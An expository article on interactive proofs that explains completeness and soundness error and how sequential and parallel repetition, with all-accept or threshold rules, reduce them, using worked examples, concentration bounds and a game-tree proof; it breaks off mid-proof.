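# Completeness error, soundness error and error reduction by repetition in interactive proofs

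## The two ways an interactive proof can fail

An interactive proof is a conversation in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. The prover has unlimited computing power, but the number of steps the verifier takes may grow no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length. The verifier uses random bits, called coins, to choose questions that the prover cannot foresee. After the last message, the verifier accepts or rejects the claim.

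The verifier does not trust the prover. If it did, no proof would be necessary, as Goldreich (2008) remarks in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*. Because the verifier's questions are random, its decision can be wrong in two ways. It can reject a true claim even though the prover is honest, and the probability of this is the completeness error. It can also accept a false claim because a dishonest prover got lucky, and the highest probability with which any prover can achieve this is the soundness error.

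Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff presented this idea at a conference in 1985, and László Babai independently presented his own version at the same conference. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) wanted to extend the notion of proof from what can be written in a book to what a lecturer can explain in class, where listeners interrupt with questions. They also wanted to measure how much a proof reveals beyond the truth of its claim. Babai, more narrowly, was looking for the smallest extension of written proof that would cover some problems about groups of matrices, which seemed to have no short written proofs. Babai and Moran (1988) later set out his version at length in *Arthur-Merlin Games*, with King Arthur as the verifier and Merlin, who is brilliant but untrustworthy, as the prover. The journal versions of the two papers shared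 the 1993 Gödel Prize, a major award in theoretical computer science (ACM SIGACT, *1993 Gödel Prize*).

### A test with two balls

Suppose a prover hands a colour-blind verifier two balls and claims that they differ in colour. The balls look the same to the verifier. To test the claim, the verifier holds one ball in each hand and shows them to the prover. The verifier then puts both hands behind their back, flips a coin, and swaps the balls only if it lands heads. The verifier shows the balls again and asks whether they were swapped, accepting the claim if the prover answers correctly and rejecting it otherwise.

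If the balls differ, a prover with normal sight always answers correctly. If they are identical, the prover sees the same thing whether or not they were swapped, so its answer cannot depend on the coin. If it answers "swapped" with probability q, it is right with probability ½·q + ½·(1 − q), which equals ½ for every q. The soundness error is therefore exactly ½, however intelligent the prover is and however much computing power it has.

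That calculation assumes that the coin is fair and that the balls are alike in everything except, perhaps, colour. If the verifier swaps the balls seven times in ten, a cheating prover who always answers "swapped" succeeds with probability 0.7. If one ball has a scratch, the prover could follow it from hand to hand and win every time with a false claim. The verifier does not need to know anything about the prover's character or methods. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a verifier need trust only the randomness of its own coins.

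The mathematical examples in the literature have much the same structure as the test with the balls. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points turns one into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the renaming. Goldreich notes that there seems to be no comparably short way to show that they are not, but an interactive test works. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs, scrambles the names of its points, sends the result and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are isomorphic, a scrambled copy of the first looks exactly like a scrambled copy of the second, so the prover can only guess and is right with probability ½, as with the balls.

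### What the definition requires

A prover strategy is a rule that fixes the prover's next message from the claim and the messages so far. Write c and s for two probabilities. A protocol is an interactive proof for some set of true claims if it meets two conditions:

- Completeness: for every true claim, there is a prover strategy with which the verifier accepts with probability at least c.
- Soundness: for every false claim, and for every prover strategy, the verifier accepts with probability at most s.

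The completeness error is 1 − c, and the soundness error is s. A protocol with c = 1 has perfect completeness. The ball test has perfect completeness if the prover can always tell the balls apart.

Completeness needs only one good prover strategy, while soundness has to hold against every strategy, including ones nobody has thought of yet. A prover who can see the colours but deliberately answers wrongly will get a true claim rejected, and this does not count against the protocol. A designer can therefore establish completeness by writing down an honest prover and checking that it works, but soundness requires an argument that covers all possible prover behaviour. That argument is usually harder than it was for the balls, where one line was enough because the prover's view contained no information about the coin.

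A rejection does not by itself show that a claim is false, because the verifier may reject a true claim when the prover argues for it badly. The definition requires true claims to have convincing proofs and false claims to lack them, but it does not require false claims to have convincing refutations.

Both probabilities are over the verifier's coins, with the claim held fixed. A soundness error of ½ therefore does not mean that half of the claims the verifier accepts are false. If people only ever bring identical balls, every claim the verifier accepts is false, and s is still ½. The guarantee holds for each claim separately, including the worst one, so s is not an average over claims either. A verifier that always rejects 99 out of 100 false claims but can always be made to accept the hundredth has a soundness error of 1, even though it errs on only 1% of them.

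Definitions differ on whether the error probabilities are taken over the prover's coins as well as the verifier's. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff used the verifier's coins alone in their conference paper, but both parties' coins in the journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989). The choice does not affect soundness, because a randomised cheating prover's chance of success is an average over deterministic provers and so cannot exceed that of the best one. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, use this averaging argument to show that interactive proofs can establish nothing more when the prover is randomised.

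The prover's randomness can affect completeness, because an honest prover may make mistakes. Suppose the light is poor and the honest prover misjudges the balls one time in ten, at random. The verifier then accepts a true claim with probability 0.9, so c = 0.9 and the completeness error is 0.1. The soundness error stays at ½, since it doesn't depend on the honest prover. Here c is the probability of acceptance with the honest prover who actually takes the test. This follows Goldreich, who makes a particular honest prover part of the proof system. Under the definition above, c would still be 1, because a prover with better eyes exists, so Goldreich's convention is more useful when the prover is fallible.

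### Hidden coins and visible coins

If the prover can see the coin in the ball test, it knows whether the verifier swapped the balls, so it can answer correctly every time and get the false claim accepted with probability 1. The graph protocol fails in the same way if its coin is visible. Both protocols use private coins, meaning randomness that the verifier keeps hidden, as in the model that Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff proposed.

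In Babai's model, the verifier, Arthur, cannot keep his coins private. The protocol is public-coin, meaning that each of his messages consists only of fresh random bits, so the prover, Merlin, sees the coins as Arthur draws them. This still constrains cheating because Merlin must commit to each answer before he sees Arthur's next coins.

Private coins do not extend interactive proofs to more sets of claims. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed in 1986 that any set of claims with a private-coin proof of k messages also has a public-coin proof of k + 2 messages. Vasudevan (2021), in *Resources in Interactive Proofs*, presents this result and the main ideas of its proof. The public-coin proof is a new protocol, and revealing the coins in the old one does not produce it.

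The graph problem shows how this can work. Suppose two graphs on six points each have no symmetry. Each then has 720 differently named versions, one for every ordering of the six names. If the graphs are not isomorphic, the two sets of versions don't overlap and together contain 1,440 graphs. If they are isomorphic, the sets are identical, so together they contain only 720. The verifier can therefore test the claim that the graphs are not isomorphic by testing the size of the combined set, using random choices that the prover can see.

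The protocol that Arora and Barak describe for this purpose uses a hash function, a rule that assigns every possible graph to one of a number of slots, for which 4,096 is suitable here. The verifier draws the rule at random from a collection in which any two graphs land in slots independently, draws a slot at random, and sends both to the prover. The prover then has to find a graph in the set that lands in that slot and supply the renaming that shows it belongs to the set. If the set has 720 members, the probability that any of them lands there is at most 720/4,096, or about 0.18, even though the prover sees all of the verifier's random choices. If the set has 1,440 members, the probability is at least 0.28, which is about 0.35 minus at most 0.06 for the cases in which two members share the slot.

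Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion can make the honest prover's running time grow faster than any fixed power of its original running time, as Arnon and Rothblum (2021) point out in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*. This doesn't matter in a theory that assumes all-powerful provers, but it could make the prover too slow to run on a real computer.

### Why there has to be a gap

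The hashing protocol is a working interactive proof even though its completeness error may be as high as 0.72, which means the verifier may reject a true claim more often than not. It works because the verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least 0.28 and a false one with probability at most 0.18. The difference c − s is the gap, which here is at least 0.1. In the balls example, the gap is 0.5 with a perfect prover and 0.4 with the prover who errs one time in ten.

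Either error is easy to eliminate if the other does not matter. A verifier who accepts everything has c = s = 1, one who rejects everything has c = s = 0, and one who ignores the prover and flips a coin has c = s = ½. In each case the gap c − s is zero and the verifier learns nothing about the claim. When the gap is positive, the verifier's decision carries some information, and repeating the test can make the result more reliable. Without a positive gap, a cheating prover with a false claim may be accepted as often as an honest prover with a true one, so even many runs may not distinguish them.

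A gap that shrinks too quickly is hardly better than no gap. Babai and Moran required Merlin's chance of winning to be above ½ by a fixed margin for true claims and below ½ by a fixed margin for false ones. They contrasted this with Christos Papadimitriou's "games against nature", which lack this condition. Without it, a protocol can in theory cover a much wider range of claims, at least when the number of messages is fixed, but the probabilities for true and false claims may be so close that no verifier with a realistic amount of time could tell them apart.

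Textbooks commonly set c at 2/3 and s at 1/3. Tramèr (2019), in *Interactive Proofs*, calls these numbers arbitrary choices made for simplicity, and Vasudevan says much the same. Goldreich's definition has c = 1 and s = ½, while Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff required both errors to fall, as claims get longer, below one over any fixed power of the length. Without repetition, the ball test with a perfect prover meets Goldreich's definition but not the textbook one, since its soundness error of ½ is more than 1/3. With the fallible prover it meets neither. These differences matter little, because repetition can shrink both errors as long as there is a reasonable gap between c and s to begin with.

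Requiring a soundness error of exactly zero would limit interactive proofs to claims that have short written proofs, the class of problems called NP. If no prover could ever get a false claim accepted, whatever the verifier's coins, then a single accepting conversation, written out with those coins, would prove the claim. The prover could send this transcript, and the verifier could check it without asking anything. With some soundness error allowed, interactive proofs reach every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory (the class PSPACE), which most researchers believe to be far larger than NP. By contrast, a protocol's designer can remove completeness error altogether without changing which claims have interactive proofs.

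## Running the test again and again in sequence

A soundness error of ½ is too high for most purposes, but the verifier can reduce it by repeating the protocol. In sequential repetition, the two parties run the protocol k times on the same claim, starting each run only after the previous one has ended. The verifier tosses new coins for each run and keeps only the verdicts from earlier runs.

The verifier then needs a rule for combining k verdicts into one. *Parallel Repetition Theorems for Interactive Arguments* (Chung and Liu, 2010) describes two. Under the all-accept rule, the verifier accepts the claim only if it accepts in every run. Under the threshold rule, it accepts the claim if it accepts in at least t of the k runs, where it fixes t in advance.

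### Accepting only if every run succeeds

If the runs were independent, a false claim would survive all k of them with probability at most s^k. But the prover can remember earlier runs. If it hears the verdict after each run of the ball test, for example, it can work out which way the coin fell and use that in later runs. A proof that the soundness error is s^k has to show that such knowledge does not help the prover.

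Vasudevan gives a proof of this kind. For a false claim and any prover strategy for the whole series, the probability that every run succeeds is a product of k factors: the probability that the first run succeeds, times the probability that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on. If one factor, say the fifth, were larger than s, a prover facing only a single run could first simulate four runs privately, playing both prover and verifier, and start over until all four succeed. It could then treat the real run as the fifth. The real verifier's coins are independent of the simulation, just as a real fifth run's coins are independent of the first four runs. The prover would therefore succeed with probability greater than s, which is impossible because s is the highest probability that any strategy can achieve in a single run.

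So every factor is at most s, and their product is at most s^k. A prover who uses the best single-run strategy each time achieves this bound, so the soundness error is exactly s^k.

The rehearsal could take an extremely long time, because four successes in a row may be very unlikely. This doesn't matter for a prover with unlimited computing power. Vasudevan adds that the prover could skip the rehearsal if it started with a record of one favourable set of earlier runs.

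The proof requires every run to start under the same conditions. If the verifier swapped the balls on a fixed schedule, or if the prover could scratch one of them during the first run, the later runs would be much easier to pass than the first. The proof also requires the prover to finish each run before it sees the next question. When all k runs happen at once, the prover's answer in one run can depend on the questions in all the others, and Goldreich (2025) stresses in *On parallel repetition of interactive proof systems* that this case needs its own proof.

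With s = ½, ten runs reduce the soundness error to 1 in 1,024, and twenty reduce it to slightly less than one in a million. Babai and Moran give the example of a randomised test of whether a 300-digit number is prime. If the number is not prime, each run has a better than even chance of detecting this. The probability that 1,000 independent runs all miss it is below 2^−1000, which is much less than the probability that cosmic rays corrupt the computation. This example has no prover, but the arithmetic is the same. A prime number always passes the test, so the all-accept rule does not reduce completeness here.

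If the honest prover sometimes fails, requiring it to pass every run can greatly increase the completeness error. An honest prover who plays each run separately passes all k of them with probability c^k. In the ball test, s = ½, and a prover who misjudges the colours one time in ten has c = 0.9. Twenty runs reduce the soundness error to about one in a million, but this prover passes them all with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the verifier rejects about 88% of true claims.

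Under the all-accept rule, the gap widens from 0.4 for a single run to 0.60 at three runs, then shrinks to 0.12 by twenty runs. An acceptance after twenty runs is very strong evidence, because it is about 127,000 times as likely for a true claim with this honest prover as for a false claim with the best cheating one. But a rejection is very weak evidence that the claim is false. The all-accept rule works well for k runs only when the completeness error of a single run is far below 1/k. The completeness error after k runs is at most k times that of one run, so a prover who fails once in 10,000 runs will fail a series of twenty at most 0.2% of the time.

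### Accepting if enough runs succeed

Over 100 runs, the honest prover in this example succeeds 90 times on average, while a cheating prover succeeds at most 50 times on average. If the verifier sets the threshold t between 50 and 90, an honest prover can fail a few runs and still pass, but a cheating prover would have to be unusually lucky to reach t.

The soundness of this rule is a little harder to prove because a cheating prover no longer has to win every run. It might, for instance, play differently depending on whether it is ahead or behind. Bharti (2026), in *Beyond IP = PSPACE and QIP = PSPACE*, shows that the next run of a false claim succeeds with probability at most s, whatever the record of successes and failures so far. The reasoning resembles Vasudevan's, but it allows for any earlier record instead of only an unbroken series of successes. The proof covers provers who can exploit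 any of a broad family of physical theories, including quantum theory and some hypothetical theories that allow stronger correlations.

*Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) gives an argument that turns this limit on each run into a limit on the total number of successes. Suppose that each run comes with a lottery ticket that wins with probability s, independently of everything else. If the ticket loses, the run fails. If it wins, the run succeeds with probability p/s, where p is the prover's actual chance of success in this run, given the record so far. This is a valid probability because p is at most s. The run then succeeds with probability s × p/s = p, so the lottery reproduces the behaviour of the real series exactly. Since no run can succeed without a winning ticket, the number of successes never exceeds the number of winning tickets.

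The number of winning tickets follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability s. A cheating prover is therefore no more likely to get at least t successes than the coin is to land heads at least t times, however the prover adapts. For a threshold of 8 out of 10 and s = ½, 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 of the 1,024 possible sequences have at least 8 heads, which gives a soundness error of about 5.5%. An honest prover with c = 0.9 gets fewer than 8 successes about 7% of the time.

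For longer series, the usual simple formula comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives its general form. For k independent events, the probability that the number that occur exceeds its expected value by d or more is at most exp(−2d²/k), where exp(x) means e^x and e is about 2.718. The same limit applies to falling short by d or more.

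Now put the threshold halfway between the two averages, at t = k(c + s)/2, rounded up if necessary. For a false claim, the expected number of winning tickets is ks, so to reach t it has to exceed its expected value by at least k(c − s)/2. For a true claim, the honest prover has to fall short of an average of kc by more than the same amount. Substituting d = k(c − s)/2 into Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound for both errors:

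exp(−k(c − s)²/2)

To make both errors at most δ, it is therefore enough to take

k ≥ 2 ln(1/δ)/(c − s)²

where ln is the natural logarithm. With the textbook values c = 2/3 and s = 1/3, 249 runs make both errors less than one in a million. *Quantum Interactive Proofs of Proximity* (2026) contains the same formula, up to a constant factor, for protocols with quantum messages.

The table gives the results of several rules when c = 0.9 and s = ½.

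| Successes required | Soundness error | Completeness error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 8 of 10 | 5.5% | 7% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.1% | 65% |
| 20 of 20 | 1 in a million | 88% |
| 70 of 100, Hoeffding's bound | 3.4 in 10,000 | 3.4 in 10,000 |
| 70 of 100, exact | 3.9 in 100,000 | 6 in a billion |
| 74 of 100, exact | 0.8 in a million | 1.2 in a million |

Hoeffding's bound is valid but often much larger than the true error. With a threshold of 70 successes in 100 runs, it overstates the soundness error by a factor of about nine and the completeness error by a factor of more than 50,000. The bound allows for the largest fluctuations that any success probability could produce, but the number of successes varies much less for a prover who is right 90% of the time than the number of heads does for a fair coin. For the same reason, a threshold above the midpoint works better here. Raising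 it from 70 to 74 makes the verifier slightly more likely to reject an honest prover and much less likely to accept a cheating one, which brings both errors to about one in a million with 100 runs. Hoeffding's formula gives 173 runs for the same errors. The bound is nearly useless for short series. With a threshold of 7 successes in 10 runs, it gives 45% for both errors, while the true figures are 17% for soundness and 1.3% for completeness.

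The best threshold can be far from half of the runs. In the hashing protocol for graphs, if c is close to 0.28 and s to 0.18, a majority vote over many runs would almost always reject. A verifier who accepts when at least 23% of the runs succeed can bring both errors below one in a thousand, although this takes 1,382 runs by Hoeffding's formula.

### How many runs a small gap requires

The number of runs k depends on the target error only through its logarithm, so lowering the target from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles k. It is also inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of runs.

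This square reflects how chance fluctuations grow, not just Hoeffding's method. Suppose c and s are both close to ½ and differ by 0.001. After 10,000 runs, an honest prover is ahead of a cheating one by 10 successes on average, but chance typically moves either total by about 50, which hides the difference. After a million runs, the average difference is 1,000 and the typical fluctuation is 500. The difference grows in proportion to k and the fluctuation in proportion to √k, so the difference starts to stand out when k is around 1/(c − s)².

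Bun (2023), in *Error Reduction, BPP ⊆ P/poly, BPP ⊆ PH*, does the same calculation for randomised algorithms. Let n be the length of the input. An algorithm that is right with probability 1/2 + 1/n² needs on the order of n⁴ runs to be right two-thirds of the time. That may be slow, but a fixed power of the input length counts as efficient in complexity theory. If the advantage over 1/2 is only 2^−n, reducing the error to 2^−n takes on the order of n·2^(2n) runs. For n = 50, the factor 2^(2n) alone is about 10^30, and that many runs would take some 40 trillion years at a billion per second. A verifier who must finish in reasonable time can therefore use repetition to widen a gap of 1/n² but not one of 2^−n.

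If the completeness error is zero, the number of runs needed grows much more slowly as the gap shrinks. With c = 1 and s = 0.99, 1,375 runs under the all-accept rule bring the soundness error down to 0.99^1375, which is just under one in a million. With the same gap of 0.01 but c = 0.505 and s = 0.495, Hoeffding's formula gives about 276,000 runs. A protocol with perfect completeness needs a number of runs proportional to 1/(1 − s) rather than to its square, because a single failure exposes a false claim. Bun gives the matching result for algorithms that can err in only one direction.

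### What the runs cost

Suppose a single run takes r rounds (a round is a question and its answer), exchanges m bits in total and uses b random bits. The table compares k runs in sequence with k runs in parallel.

| | One run | k runs in sequence | k runs at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | r | kr | r |
| Bits exchanged in total | m | km | km |
| Length of each message | as in one run | as in one run | k times as long |
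| Verifier's random bits | b | kb | kb |

The computing time of both parties grows roughly k-fold in either case. The main disadvantage of sequential repetition is that it increases the number of rounds. *Parallel Repetition for Post-Quantum Arguments* (2025) describes this as an undesirable side effect, and the University of Ottawa's *Computational Complexity Lecture 9* (2023) prefers parallel runs for this reason. If a protocol has ten rounds and the prover takes a second to answer each question, 100 runs in sequence need 1,000 exchanges and take over a quarter of an hour, while 100 runs in parallel need only ten exchanges. The number of rounds also matters in theory, because researchers classify interactive proofs by how many messages they use. Bharti points out that sequential repetition cannot by itself reduce the error of a proof that has to stay within a fixed number of messages. However,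 Chung and Liu note that sequential repetition, unlike parallel repetition, reduces soundness error in every known setting.

Sequential runs also let the verifier stop once the outcome is certain. Under the all-accept rule, it can reject at the first failure. If s = ½ and the claim is false, the first failure comes within two runs on average when the series is long, and sooner if the prover plays badly. Under the rule of 74 out of 100, the verifier can stop after 74 successes or 27 failures, whichever comes first. That takes about 54 runs on average for a cheating prover who succeeds half the time, and about 82 for the honest prover. Stopping early this way doesn't change either error, because the remaining runs could not have altered the verdict. But the verifier must not stop just because the results look good so far. If it accepted as soon as at least 74% of the runs to date had succeeded,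 a cheating prover would win after a single run half the time.

The number of random bits usually matters less than the number of rounds, but it can also be reduced. Bellare, Goldreich and Goldwasser (1991), in *Randomness in Interactive Proofs*, considered public-coin proofs in which both errors are at most 1/3 and the verifier sends ℓ random bits in each round. Reducing the errors to 2^−h with independent parallel copies takes on the order of hℓ random bits per round. Their method takes only on the order of h + ℓ, with the same number of rounds. For ℓ = 1,000 and h = 100, that is 1,100 bits instead of 100,000, up to constant factors. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a few random bits into many that look random to anyone with limited computing power. They point out that using one here would not be safe, because the prover has unlimited computing power and could tell its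 output from truly random bits.

Instead, the verifier sends a short random seed of two numbers, x and y, and both parties compute the coins for copy number i as x·i + y, using a form of arithmetic that keeps every result ℓ bits long. The coins of any two copies are then independent, but those of three or more are not. This is enough to make the proportion of successful copies reliable, but the probability of a misleading result falls only in inverse proportion to the number of copies, not exponentially. To get exponentially small errors, Bellare and colleagues play many blocks of such copies at once and choose the seeds by a random walk on an expander graph, a network in which each point has only a few links but a random walk soon spreads out evenly. Each seed after the first then needs far fewer random bits than an independently chosen one. The verifier accepts if at least half of the copies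 succeed in at least half of the blocks.

These methods reduce the number of random coins but not the number of checks. With the constants in Bellare and colleagues' proof, reducing errors of 1/3 to 2^−20 in a one-round protocol takes roughly nine billion copies, whereas 250 independent copies are enough by Hoeffding's formula. Bellare and colleagues also describe a more efficient method for the simpler task of estimating the average of a fixed function, where no prover is adapting its answers. They note that even for this task, any method that gets within ε of the average, except with probability δ, must sample the function on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² times, however it chooses its random bits.

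## Running all copies at once with a single prover

Running all k copies of a protocol at once saves rounds, but it lets the prover see every question in a round before answering any of them. The prover can then base its answer in one copy on the questions in the others, so its successes may not be independent even though the verifier tosses its coins independently for each copy.

A small game shows that linking copies can be useful. Suppose a claim is false, and the verifier tests it by sending 0 or 1 with equal probability, to which the prover replies A or B. After a 0, the verifier accepts A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.6. After a 1, it accepts A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.4. The verifier's hidden coins determine whether it accepts in each case. The prover's best strategy is to answer B after a 0 and A after a 1, so the value of the game, meaning the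 highest success probability the prover can achieve, is (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.7.

Suppose the verifier runs two copies at once and the prover wants exactly one to succeed. If the prover treats the copies separately, it can do no better than to try to win the first and lose the second. Its best play in a single copy succeeds with probability 0.7 and its worst with probability 0.3, so it gets exactly one success with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it looks at both questions first and they differ, it can try to win the copy with the 1 and lose the copy with the 0, which works with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they are the same, it can win one and lose the other with probability 0.56. The average is 0.62, which is higher than the prover can reach by treating the copies separately.

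A cheating prover has no reason to want exactly one success. But given the example, we need a proof that a prover who wants all or most of its copies to succeed cannot gain a similar advantage.

### The game-tree proof

Goldreich proves the result for the all-accept rule and describes it as folklore. The proof models the conversation as a game tree, in which each node is a possible conversation so far. When the verifier speaks next, the branches are the messages it might send, each with its own probability, and when the prover speaks next, they are all the replies it could give. A leaf consists of a finished conversation and the verifier's coins, which together determine whether the verifier accepts.

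Every node then gets a value, starting from the leaves:

- A leaf is worth 1 if the verifier accepts there and 0 if it rejects.
- A prover node is worth the maximum of the nodes just below it, because the prover can choose the best reply.
- A verifier node is worth the average of the nodes just below it, weighted by their probabilities.

The value of the first node, the root, is the value of the whole game. Goldreich treats the verifier's private coins as one last message, sent after the prover has finished answering. The tree can be far too large to draw, but this does not matter because it is used only in the proof.

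Running k copies at once produces a much larger joint tree. Each of its nodes corresponds to a list of k nodes in the original tree, one for each copy. Goldreich proves by induction that the value of a joint node is the product of the values of those k nodes. He first checks the leaves, then shows that if the statement holds at one level, it also holds at the level above.

At a leaf, the verifier accepts only if every copy accepts. A product of ones and zeros is 1 only if every factor is 1, so the statement holds.

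At a prover node, the prover can choose any combination of replies, one for each copy. By the previous step, the value of each combination is the product of k values, one from each copy. None of these values is negative, so the prover gets the largest product by choosing the reply with the largest value in each copy. The value of the joint node is therefore the product of the k maxima.

At a verifier node, the verifier draws its k messages independently. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so the value of the joint node is the product of the k averages.

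At the root, each of the k values is s, so the soundness error is exactly s^k, the same as for runs in sequence. Seeing all the questions does not help the prover, because the other copies multiply its chances by some factor, and the best reply in any one copy is the same whatever that factor is.

The table shows this for two copies of the game with replies A and B. Each entry is the probability that both copies succeed, and "A, B" means the prover answers A in the first copy and B in the second.

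| Questions | A, A | A, B | B, A | B, B | Value of the joint node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

In a single copy, the prover node has value 0.6 after question 0 and 0.8 after question 1. The four joint nodes have values 0.6 × 0.6, 0.6 × 0.8, 0.8 × 0.6 and 0.8 × 0.8, as the proof requires. The four pairs of questions are equally likely, so the value of the joint game is (0.36 + 0.48 + 0.48 + 0.64)/4 = 0.49, which is 0.7².

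The same proof works if each copy tests a different claim, as Goldreich points out. The probability that the verifier accepts all the claims is at most the product of the highest probabilities with which a prover could get each one accepted on its own. Suppose a prover submits 20 claims at once, three of them false, to a protocol with a soundness error of ½. Even if the verifier always accepts the true claims, it accepts all 20 with probability at most (½)³ = 1/8, so the prover cannot use its conversations about the true claims to get the false ones accepted.

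Pass and Venkitasubramaniam (2012) give another proof of the s^k bound for public-coin protocols in *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Constant-Round Arthur-Merlin Games*. They turn a prover who can cheat k copies at once into one who can cheat a single copy. The new prover puts the real verifier in one of the k positions at random and plays the verifier itself in the other k − 1 copies, where it sends the old prover whichever messages most favour success in the real copy. If the old prover gets all k copies accepted with probability p, the new one gets the real copy accepted with probability at least p^(1/k). For example, a prover who could pass two copies half the time could be used to pass one copy at least 71% of the time, which is impossible for a game whose value is 0.7.

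Finding the most favourable messages can take an enormous amount of computation, but a prover with unlimited computing power can still do it. Goldreich warns that playing each copy separately is not always best when there are several provers or when the prover's computing power is limited. The s^k bound can still hold against limited provers for suitable protocols. In *Tight Post-Quantum Parallel Repetition for Private-Coin Arguments*, Brakerski, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove it, up to a negligible extra term, for a verifier that encrypts its messages.

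### From the all-accept rule to a threshold

If the honest prover sometimes fails, parallel repetition needs a threshold rule, just as sequential repetition does. Completeness is no harder to prove than in the sequential case, because the honest prover plays each copy separately. Its successes are therefore independent, and their number has the same distribution as in sequential runs.

Soundness is harder to prove. The argument for sequential runs used the chance of success in the next run, given the record so far. When all copies finish together, there is no such record, so Goldreich instead derives the threshold result from the all-accept result.

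His simplest version covers a majority vote when s is below ¼. If at least half of the k copies succeed, then some group of k/2 copies all succeed. For any particular group, the probability that all its copies succeed is at most s^(k/2). Otherwise, a prover facing only those k/2 copies could simulate the verifier in the other copies and exceed the bound for the all-accept rule.

The number of ways to choose half of the k copies, written C(k, k/2), is less than 2^k. By the union bound, the probability that every copy in at least one of these groups succeeds is at most the sum of the groups' separate probabilities. The soundness error is therefore less than 2^k × s^(k/2) = (4s)^(k/2), which shrinks exponentially with k if s is below ¼.

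With s = 0.2 and 100 copies, the bound C(100, 50) × 0.2^50 is about 1.1 in a million. With s = 0.3, it is 724, which is useless because a probability is never more than 1. A higher threshold helps a little. Goldreich notes that requiring 66% of the copies to succeed is enough to handle s = 1/3. But an honest prover with the textbook value c = 2/3 would, on average, succeed in barely more than 66% of the copies. By Hoeffding's bound, it would take about 155,000 copies to reduce its completeness error to one in a million, whereas 249 runs in sequence are enough to reduce both errors to that level.

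The union bound is loose because it counts the same outcome many times. If 60 of 100 copies succeed, for instance, those 60 contain about 75 billion different groups of 50, and the sum counts the outcome once for each group.

Alessandro Panconesi and Aravind Srinivasan published a result in 1997 that avoids this problem. Goldreich calls it the generalized Chernoff bound and regrets that it is not better known. Suppose that for every group of copies, the probability that all of them succeed is at most s raised to the size of the group. Then, for any fraction γ larger than s, the probability that at least γk of the k copies succeed is at most

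exp(−2(γ − s)²k)

This is the same as Hoeffding's bound for independent events, but it doesn't require the successes to be independent. It requires only the limit on groups, which the game-tree proof establishes.

Linial and Luria (2014) give a short argument in *Chernoff's Inequality* that shows why such a result is possible. They also count groups, but use smaller ones and correct for the repeated counting. In the case where the union bound failed, with s = 0.3, 100 copies and a threshold of 50, we can count groups of 29.

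If at least 50 copies succeed, then there are at least C(50, 29), or about 67 trillion, groups of 29 copies in which every copy succeeds. All the copies in a given group of 29 succeed with probability at most 0.3^29, and there are C(100, 29) groups of that size, so the average number of fully successful groups is at most about 8.5 billion. Since this number is never negative, the probability that it reaches 67 trillion, and so the probability that at least 50 copies succeed, is at most 8.5 billion divided by 67 trillion, or about 1.3 in 10,000.

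*Constructive Proofs of Concentration Bounds* (Impagliazzo and Kabanets, 2010) uses a group of random size instead. Each copy joins the group independently with probability λ. Averaged over all possible groups, the probability that every member succeeds is at most (1 − λ + λs)^k. If at least γk copies succeed, then at most (1 − γ)k fail, so the group contains no failed copies with probability at least (1 − λ)^((1−γ)k). The probability of at least γk successes is therefore at most the first bound divided by the second.

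For s = ½ and a threshold of 70 out of 100, the best choice is λ = 4/7, which gives a bound of 2.7 in 10,000, slightly better than the 3.4 in 10,000 from Hoeffding's formula. Impagliazzo and Kabanets conclude from their proof that wherever an s^k bound holds for passing all of a set of tests, a matching bound holds for passing too many of them. One of their examples is a website that uses several distorted-text puzzles at once to tell people from bots and has to allow for human mistakes.

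Goldreich uses the bound to analyze a majority vote for any s below ½. If s = ½ − δ, the soundness error of k copies is at most exp(−2δ²k). More generally, when the threshold is halfway between ks and kc, both errors have the same bound as in sequential repetition, so the same number of copies suffices.

### Why the prover gains nothing by linking copies

The generalized Chernoff bound limits how well a prover can do against a threshold, but it does not identify the prover's best strategy. Goldreich conjectures that the best way to win a majority vote is to play each copy as well as possible, independently of the others. He thanks Theodore Conrad and Moni Naor for pointing out that this is not necessarily correct.

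The claim is correct, and earlier work had already established it. Molina and Watrous (2011) write in *Hedging bets with correlated quantum strategies* that it "has long been known" for a single prover without quantum messages. Molina's thesis, *Parallel Repetition of Prover-Verifier Quantum Interactions* (2011), proves it for any number of rounds using semidefinite programming, a method from optimisation. Goldreich's game tree also leads to a proof, with only one change to the induction.

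The proof works for any monotone rule, meaning one where changing a copy from failure to success never turns acceptance into rejection. The all-accept rule and every threshold rule are monotone, but a rule that accepts when exactly one copy succeeds is not.

For a given monotone rule, let F(x₁, …, x_k) be the probability that the verifier accepts if the copies succeed independently with probabilities x₁, …, x_k. Under the all-accept rule, F = x₁x₂⋯x_k. Under a rule that requires at least one success from two copies, F = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂.

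If the probabilities of all the copies except copy j are fixed, F is linear in x_j, because the verifier's chance of accepting is x_j times its chance if copy j succeeds, plus (1 − x_j) times its chance if copy j fails. F also never decreases as x_j increases, because the rule is monotone and so the verifier is at least as likely to accept when copy j succeeds as when it fails.

The claim is that each joint node is worth F(x₁, …, x_k), where x₁ to x_k are now the values of the corresponding nodes in the k separate trees. The induction goes through the same three cases as before:

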